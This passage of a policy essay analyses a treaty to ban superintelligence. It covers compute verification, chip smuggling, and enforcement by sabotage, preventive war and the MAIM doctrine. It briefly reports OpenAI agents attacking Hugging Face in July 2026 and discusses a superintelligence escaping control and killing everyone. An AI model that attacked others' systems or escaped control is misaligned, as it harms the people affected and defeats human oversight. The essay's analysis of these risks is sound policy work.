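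Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise finds that researchers have to make significant progress before states can verify such rules with confidence. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two teams assume different conditions. Harack and colleagues are deliberately pessimistic, assuming for example that developers can train large models across many small sites and that armies will insist on secrecy. Scher and colleagues rely on having foreign inspectors on site and switching off whatever the inspectors can't check. A ban could therefore start soon if governments were frightened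 enough to accept that intrusion, but would otherwise have to wait for better equipment.

Nuclear inspectors have long done some of this work. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools one by one with what AI would require. A seal can prove that nobody has opened a container of uranium, and it could also prove that nobody has moved a chip. But a chip can switch from legal to illegal work in a second without being moved, and a seal would not detect the change.

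If existing models could do AI research themselves, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as how people train new ones. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing systems weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgement is now more than a year old. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were models in use, so a limit on new training wouldn't have stopped them. Checking billions of conversations and automated tasks for forbidden research would be far more intrusive than looking for large training runs, and Scher and colleagues concede that it might become impossible.

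### Export controls and smuggled chips

The United States has tried to control the movement of AI chips since October 2022, when it banned companies from selling the most advanced ones to China. The results are the best available evidence of how chips might go untracked despite a register.

Nvidia first responded by designing slightly slower chips that it could legally sell. The government banned those too a year later, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them, and DeepSeek used some to train V3. Drafters of a compute treaty should expect the same thing to happen with any numerical limit.

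Smugglers also got around the controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Scher and colleagues think the total by late 2025 was probably between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of chips. That would buy about 5,000 H100s at 2025 prices, which is under 4% of the central estimate for 2024.

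Anyone who gathered just 100,000 smuggled chips in one place could reach the draft's cap in three hours. The uncertainty in the estimates is nearly as worrying as their size. After three years of enforcement, outside experts couldn't tell within a factor of ten how many chips had leaked, and a register that began with that much uncertainty would do little to reassure China's rivals.

But smuggling under export controls is a poor guide to smuggling under a treaty. The Chinese government never agreed to the controls and had no reason to help enforce them, whereas under a treaty it would have promised to find the chips itself. Its police and tax inspectors could reach most smuggled chips if it kept that promise, but the same chips would give it a strong start on a secret project if it didn't. The smuggling record is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a treaty if the government intends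 to cheat than if it doesn't.

Chips can also leak without crossing a border, because customers can rent them over the internet. The United States tried to close that gap with the licences it announced in November 2026 for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. A treaty could deal with it more easily, since inspectors would monitor the chips regardless of where the customers were.

The American government has also reversed its own export controls. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and within a few months it allowed the sales again. A government that uses export controls as leverage in trade talks may find it hard to persuade others that it will enforce a ban for decades.

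### Whether a ban is unverifiable

The best case against verification begins with the difficulty of proving that a country has no illegal data centres. China could show inspectors a thousand that comply without ruling out one that doesn't. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that finding hidden computing power becomes intractable as the limit falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. The survey also cites Epoch AI, which has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them.

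Military sites make the problem worse, because the draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive facilities, where a government would put a secret project. As algorithms improve, the smallest dangerous cluster also shrinks towards a size that nobody can find. Cheating may also bring a decisive advantage if a hidden superintelligence project succeeds, whereas a state gains little by hiding a few old warheads. On this view, a ban would help the state most determined to cheat by restraining those that comply.

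Supporters of verification claim that inspectors need to catch only the large violations, and catch them in time. A chatbot trained in a basement that slightly exceeded the treaty's limits would break the treaty but wouldn't endanger anybody. Supporters don't claim that they could catch every violation. As the American secretary of state George Shultz said of a missile treaty in 1988, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

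How well this reply works depends on how much computing a superintelligence would require, which nobody knows. Suppose that it takes 10²⁷ operations with today's algorithms, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. Using the same optimistic speeds as before:

| Size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁷ today | Time for the same result after three years of algorithms improving threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 117 days | 4 days |
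| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 43 days |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 14 months |

Today, anyone trying to break the ban quickly would need a cluster that satellites can see. After three more years of algorithmic progress, 10,000 chips would be enough for a six-week run, and even a cluster that might escape notice would need little more than a year. The reply is therefore reasonably strong now but gets weaker as algorithms improve. If a superintelligence needs only 10²⁶ operations, much of the margin is already gone.

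Governments could also find more than Epoch's 15%, because Epoch relies on satellite pictures, permits and company documents and concentrates on large, visible sites. A government can demand sales records, question electricians and search buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that if no new chips can enter unmonitored channels, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. This is a reason to control chip factories early, while there are few of them.

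Several imperfect methods can also add up to a fairly good one. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, and has three independent ways to detect a large secret project, each with a 50% chance of success. A cheat would escape all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If the government finds nothing, the chance that its rival is complying rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125), or 89%, which is the confidence a state that barely prefers the ban would need. The 50% figures are invented, and real methods aren't fully independent, since a state that can fool satellites may also be good at silencing witnesses. Still, no single method has to be close to perfect. A state that expects to discover cheating in time to respond can keep to a ban with less than 89% confidence.

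A state could also cheat openly. The draft lets existing data centres keep their chips, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. Other countries would know within hours, but the government would need only about four months to reach 10²⁷ operations with 100,000 chips, or less than two weeks with a million. Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy their chips and dismantle the factories, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the AI services it already uses. Other proposals they mention would let each side switch off the other's chips remotely, or move important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them.

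## Threats, sabotage and war as means of enforcement

A government that expelled its inspectors could finish an illegal training run within months, or within weeks if it had enough chips. Sanctions seldom work that fast, so the other parties to a ban would have to threaten the project, sabotage it or attack it. A government that expected this would prepare for it, which would alarm everyone else. Of the six requirements for a ban that holds, the power to stop a violator is the most likely to start a war.

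### The artilect war

Hugo de Garis expects supporters and opponents of godlike machines to fight each other. In the scenario that de Garis describes, each step gives somebody a reason to take the next:

1. Robots and artificial brains become smarter every year, and the industry that makes them becomes the largest in the world.
2. Political parties form around the Cosmists, the Terrans and the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.
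3. Alarm turns to panic. Opponents assassinate the heads of companies and burn or sabotage robot factories.
4. The Terrans conclude that they must strike before artilects exist, because no human army could defeat them afterwards. They seize a world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs.
5. The Cosmists, who have followed these arguments and armed themselves, strike back.
6. The weapons of the late 21st century kill billions of people.

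The sound part is the claim in the fourth and fifth steps that time to act is running out. If opponents believe that waiting will make victory impossible, they have a reason to act early. Supporters who know this have a reason to arm, which leaves the opponents even less time. This can happen even if neither side is cruel or stupid. Campaigners want a ban before anyone builds a superintelligence because of the same deadline.

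De Garis's Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives. But if his own forecast is right, their first strike would fail and billions would die in the war, so they could not limit the deaths to a few million.

De Garis's forecast of billions of deaths is weak because it extends a graph of only three conflicts: the Napoleonic Wars (1 million deaths), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Growth from 1 million around 1810 to 70 million around 1942 would, at the same rate, give about 7 billion by 2085. It would also give about a billion for a major war today, but no war since 1945 has come close to the toll of the Second World War. The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people in the mid-19th century, about as many as the First World War. Existing nuclear weapons are probably enough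 for a war to kill billions, but the three conflicts De Garis chose don't show that such a war will happen.

The division into two camps is also too simple. Most people in de Garis's own audiences were torn, and in polls many people prefer standards or a delay to either extreme. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who debated him in a BBC programme, argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that people will gradually merge with their machines, which would blur the line between the camps. De Garis replies that Terrans would treat Cyborgs as Cosmists, and that seeing more of them in daily life would hasten the first strike. That may be true of the most committed Terrans, but it is harder to believe of people whose parents or children have the implants.

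*Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) gives a version of the scenario, taken from an interview in Wired, in which the Cosmists flee into space to build their artilects and the Terrans pursue them. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a calmer outcome, in which the machines would also leave but would let the Earth alone for some time. The two outcomes differ partly in whether opponents could tolerate artilects that existed somewhere else. Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence could not, since they think one built anywhere would threaten everybody.

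De Garis's prediction of a world government is the biggest problem for his argument. He thinks one is likely to exist by the middle of the century, yet he also expects the American and Chinese defence ministries to keep developing intelligent machines because neither can let the other get ahead. A world government with real power would end that rivalry and could enforce a ban with police and courts. Without one, the Terrans would have no single institution to seize and would have to work through their own governments, and the main danger would be a war between states.

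### Why a shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides want. Two states that could foresee the result should therefore prefer to divide what is in dispute roughly as the war would, and avoid the damage. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such a bargain exists under very broad conditions, so a theory of war has to explain why states fail to reach it.

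He gives two main reasons. The first is that states have private information about their strength and a motive to bluff about it. The second is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Preventive war falls under the second. A rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength if that prevented an attack today, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was strong.

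As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 in this decade and another 100 in the next. A war today would settle the division for both decades and cost each side 10. The worried state has a 60% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance once its rival has a superintelligence.

Attacking today is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10, or 110, to the worried state, and leaves its rival with 70. Together that is 180 out of a possible 200, so a peaceful split of 120 to 80 would make both better off. But in the next decade a war would be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10, or 0, to the worried state, so its rival would no longer have to give it anything. Even if the rival handed over the whole 100 today, that would be less than the 110 from attacking, so the worried state attacks.

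A verified ban changes the second decade. If the worried state still has a 60% chance of winning then, it can count on at least 50, because it could fight for that much (0.6 × 100 − 10). Its rival can offer 70 now and 50 later. If the rival cheats in secret and succeeds, the 50 disappears:

| What happens to superintelligence | Worried state's total if it keeps the peace | If it attacks today |
|---|---|---|
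| The rival builds one | At most 100 | 110 |
| A ban certainly holds | 120 | 110 |
| A ban has a 20% chance of failing through secret cheating | 110 | 110 |
| A ban has a 40% chance of failing through secret cheating | 100 | 110 |

On these terms, a ban prevents the war only if the chance of undetected cheating is below 20%. If a state expects inspections to reveal cheating early, it can also wait for evidence before deciding whether to go to war, because its chance of winning will still be 60% when the evidence arrives. Without inspections, it has to decide now, on suspicion. The table leaves out this benefit of inspections.

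Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems too. In principle, two states could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the fighting, if the loser could be relied on to accept the result. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, which might seem indivisible because one state would build it first. The United States and China could agree to build it together or not at all, but each would have to believe that the other would keep its promise.

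### Nuclear weapons and the cost of attacking

In the example, war does little damage. If each side lost 60 in a war instead of 10, attacking today would be worth only 60 to the worried state, and its rival could easily offer more than that even without a ban. Between nuclear powers, the losses from war could exceed everything else at stake.

Superintelligence would weaken this restraint if it let a country disarm an enemy. Fearon doubts that it could in a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. This would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. The defender could also add decoys, randomize its movements and disconnect its systems from outside networks. North Korea has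 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and even a richer or cleverer enemy would face the threat of nuclear retaliation.

If he is right, the worried state would lose much less from its rival's success than the fall from 60% to 10% implies, and would have little reason to start a war. But his argument assumes that a state controls the superintelligence. A nuclear arsenal would not reassure leaders who expect the superintelligence to escape and kill everyone. The most dangerous pairing may therefore be a state that expects loss of control and a rival that is confident of keeping it, because the first would see an attack on its rival as self-defence, while the rival would see it as an attempt to deny it victory.

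Mistaken beliefs could also cause a war. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter in the collection, points out that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do. A government could attack a rival because it wrongly believed the rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Companies that advertise the imminent arrival of superintelligence can make this mistake more likely.

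Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on human-level AI than to stop another state from gaining a monopoly, presumably because a state that already had one would be stronger and lose less in the war. If they are right and a ban failed, the state with the monopoly could attack countries that had obeyed the ban and then tried to catch up.

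### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is less drastic than war, so a state might try it where it would never send an army. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

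The argument is that a state with the only superintelligence could either dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and that both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival. The rivals can't rely on that state's promises, but they can spy on its AI projects and damage them, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily and most laboratories are poorly protected. Each state would therefore disable any project it found threatening. Since each expects the others to do the same, none openly tries to build superintelligence.

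The responses would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally military strikes on data centres. The main trigger would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

They attach several conditions, because threats alone could easily lead to panic:

- Governments should tell one another which activities would provoke a response, and how severe it would be.
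- Data centres should stand away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- States should not protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals can no longer disrupt them by limited means.
- Inspections should eventually replace some of the spying.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid, and states that can't check on each other would keep developing them in secret. That objection doesn't apply to a ban with inspectors and penalties. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes sabotage as a path towards such an agreement, because states would have little reason to accept inspections until rivals could pressure them.

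Some supporters of a ban want states to agree on a rule first and then use force against anyone who breaks it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, each state decides for itself what counts as a violation. Both approaches assume that outsiders can recognise a dangerous stage of development and that stopping a project at that stage prevents what would have followed.

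Invented numbers like those above can illustrate the appeal of sabotage. Suppose that preserving the balance of power is worth 50 to the worried state, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project but involves a loss of 5. The expected gain is 0.5 × 50 − 5, or 20. But if a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000, a 2% risk that the sabotage leads to one cancels the gain. The decision therefore depends on judging a very small risk, which leaders probably can't do.

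### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no red line as obvious as the use of a nuclear weapon. An intelligence recursion would happen gradually, as AI systems took over the programming, then the running of experiments, then the choice of which experiments to run. A rival might object when AI systems did half of the research, or only when they did nearly all of it.

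Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how devastating, and no rival has shut down the power grid. This example offers only limited support, because a country can compete without attacking a power grid, but every laboratory gains by automating a little more of its research. Companies will keep testing a vague limit when the forbidden act is an extension of their ordinary business.

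Critics also doubt that rivals would have time to respond. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier trigger if those projections proved wrong. An earlier trigger would leave more time but would also cover more harmless research. The same trade-off led MIRI to set its compute cap so low.

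Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise the more basic objection that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. If leaders think sabotage has a 30% chance of failing, racing gives them a 30% chance of superintelligence, while restraint gives them none. The threat of sabotage then deters them only if racing also brings some further harm, such as wasted money, sanctions or the danger of war.

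Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They argue that the threat would still be useful, because the state would spend heavily on protection, progress more slowly, and reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This argument reasonably defends MAIM as a way to gain time, but it gives little support for using MAIM in place of a ban that has to last for decades.

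States can also make their projects harder to damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and Khoja expect protection to be slow and expensive enough to put a developer at a disadvantage. But companies have ordinary reasons to pay for it, since the measures that stop criminals from stealing a model also obstruct a foreign agency that wants to ruin it, and no government is likely to ask its leading laboratories to stay vulnerable to theft. Better algorithms would also make projects easier to hide.

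The last objection is that MAIM could itself cause a war, for instance if a state misread a rival's progress and attacked a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race to superintelligence already creates this danger, and that their proposals aim to reduce it through warnings and inspections. They are right that governments would think of sabotage unprompted, but they also expect, and welcome, greater tolerance of it. If governments come to treat attacks on AI projects as normal, more of them will attack, including on weak evidence.

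Mueller identifies two features of sabotage that make this worse. A government that expects to remain undetected has little fear of retaliation, and an attack that takes few resources may be worth trying even when it will probably fail. Both make small attacks likely, and a long series of them could contribute as much to a crisis as one large attack.

Other critics think the idea overrates the technology. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, uses it as a leading example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accepts that the transition could be dangerous but recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats to attack.

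### What the strike on Osirak achieved

Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest precedent. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France but not yet started. The strike achieved its immediate aim, because Iraq never made plutonium there.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced it to use a slower and more difficult method. Another political scientist, Dan Reiter, wrote in 2005 that Iraq's nuclear staff grew from about 400 scientists to about 7,000. Ten years after the attack, Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon. The programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War and the unusually intrusive inspections that followed.

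The strike delayed an Iraqi bomb, and its defenders can point out that Iraq still had none in 1991, when it mattered. But the strike also led Iraq to replace a reactor under international inspection with a larger programme that inspectors didn't know about.

An attack on a data centre would probably gain less time than that. Copies of the trained models and algorithms could survive elsewhere, and a company can build a new data centre faster than Iraq could have built a new reactor. The delay might be much longer if the countries that make advanced chips refused to replace the lost chips, which is a reason to include them in any coalition that enforces a ban. A government that lost one large cluster would have at least as strong an incentive as Iraq had to hide the next one, for example by spreading it over many small buildings.

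Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison now offers less support for MAIM. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and less than a year later the two countries were at war. The strikes were not the war's only cause, but they did not settle the matter. China, unlike Iran, also has nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

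### Violence so far

A few incidents resemble the third step of de Garis's scenario. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors because of a threat it linked to a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said he had left and that it remained committed to nonviolence. In April 2026, prosecutors accused a 20-year-old man of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's house and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt, and prosecutors said the man was carrying writings about the danger of AI to humanity.

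These are the acts of isolated people, far from a Terran movement. The closing-window argument also fails for them on its own terms, because an attack on one executive can't stop a technology that several companies in at least two countries are developing. Such an attack can easily harm the campaign for a ban, since legislators who might have met its supporters will worry about appearing to reward violence. Companies that fear attacks also become more secretive, which makes whistleblowing and inspection harder.

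States have already attacked data centres. In March 2026, during Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli attacks, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The sites provided cloud computing to ordinary customers in the region, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to slow the development of AI. The attacks show that a middling military power can reach large data centres, as MAIM assumes, but not that the threat of such attacks would deter anyone.

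### How preparation affects an agreement

Mueller notes that a state can't make its AI projects as safe as possible from attack and also leave them exposed in order to reassure its rivals. Preparations therefore differ in how they affect the chances of a ban:

| Preparation | Likely effect on a rival | Effect on a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Better intelligence, and better ways to trace attacks | Less hope of cheating or attacking in secret | Helps |
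| Protecting society against AI-enabled attack | Little alarm | Helps, because losing the race costs less |
| Plans for limited sabotage | Restraint, or a decision to hide its projects | Uncertain |
| Protected, buried or scattered data centres | Suspicion of a secret project | Hurts |

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, which prepares a country to survive losing the AGI race, would protect both the country's society and its AI industry. A rival would then have fewer ways short of war to stop that country's own AI projects.

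If both sides prepare without an agreement, harmful preparations such as protecting data centres from attack will probably outpace helpful ones such as arranging inspections. Protecting a data centre costs little compared with the chips inside it, serves the owner's interests and needs nobody's consent, while inspections need money, trust and a treaty. Each year of unregulated preparation would then leave more projects hidden and fewer mild ways to interfere with them, so a later agreement would be harder to check and more dangerous to enforce. Starting inspections first could matter a great deal. If inspectors were already in the data centres, the ability to sabotage a project would help enforce a shared rule, and a state that complied would have little to fear from it.

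A threat of force must also be believable, and in a democracy that depends partly on voters. Pollsters have asked people whether they want a ban and whether they would accept falling behind for safety, but apparently not whether they would support bombing another country's data centre to enforce a ban. A majority could easily favour a ban but oppose the bombing. A rival that knew this would take the threat less seriously, and might start building even though the government was prepared to attack.
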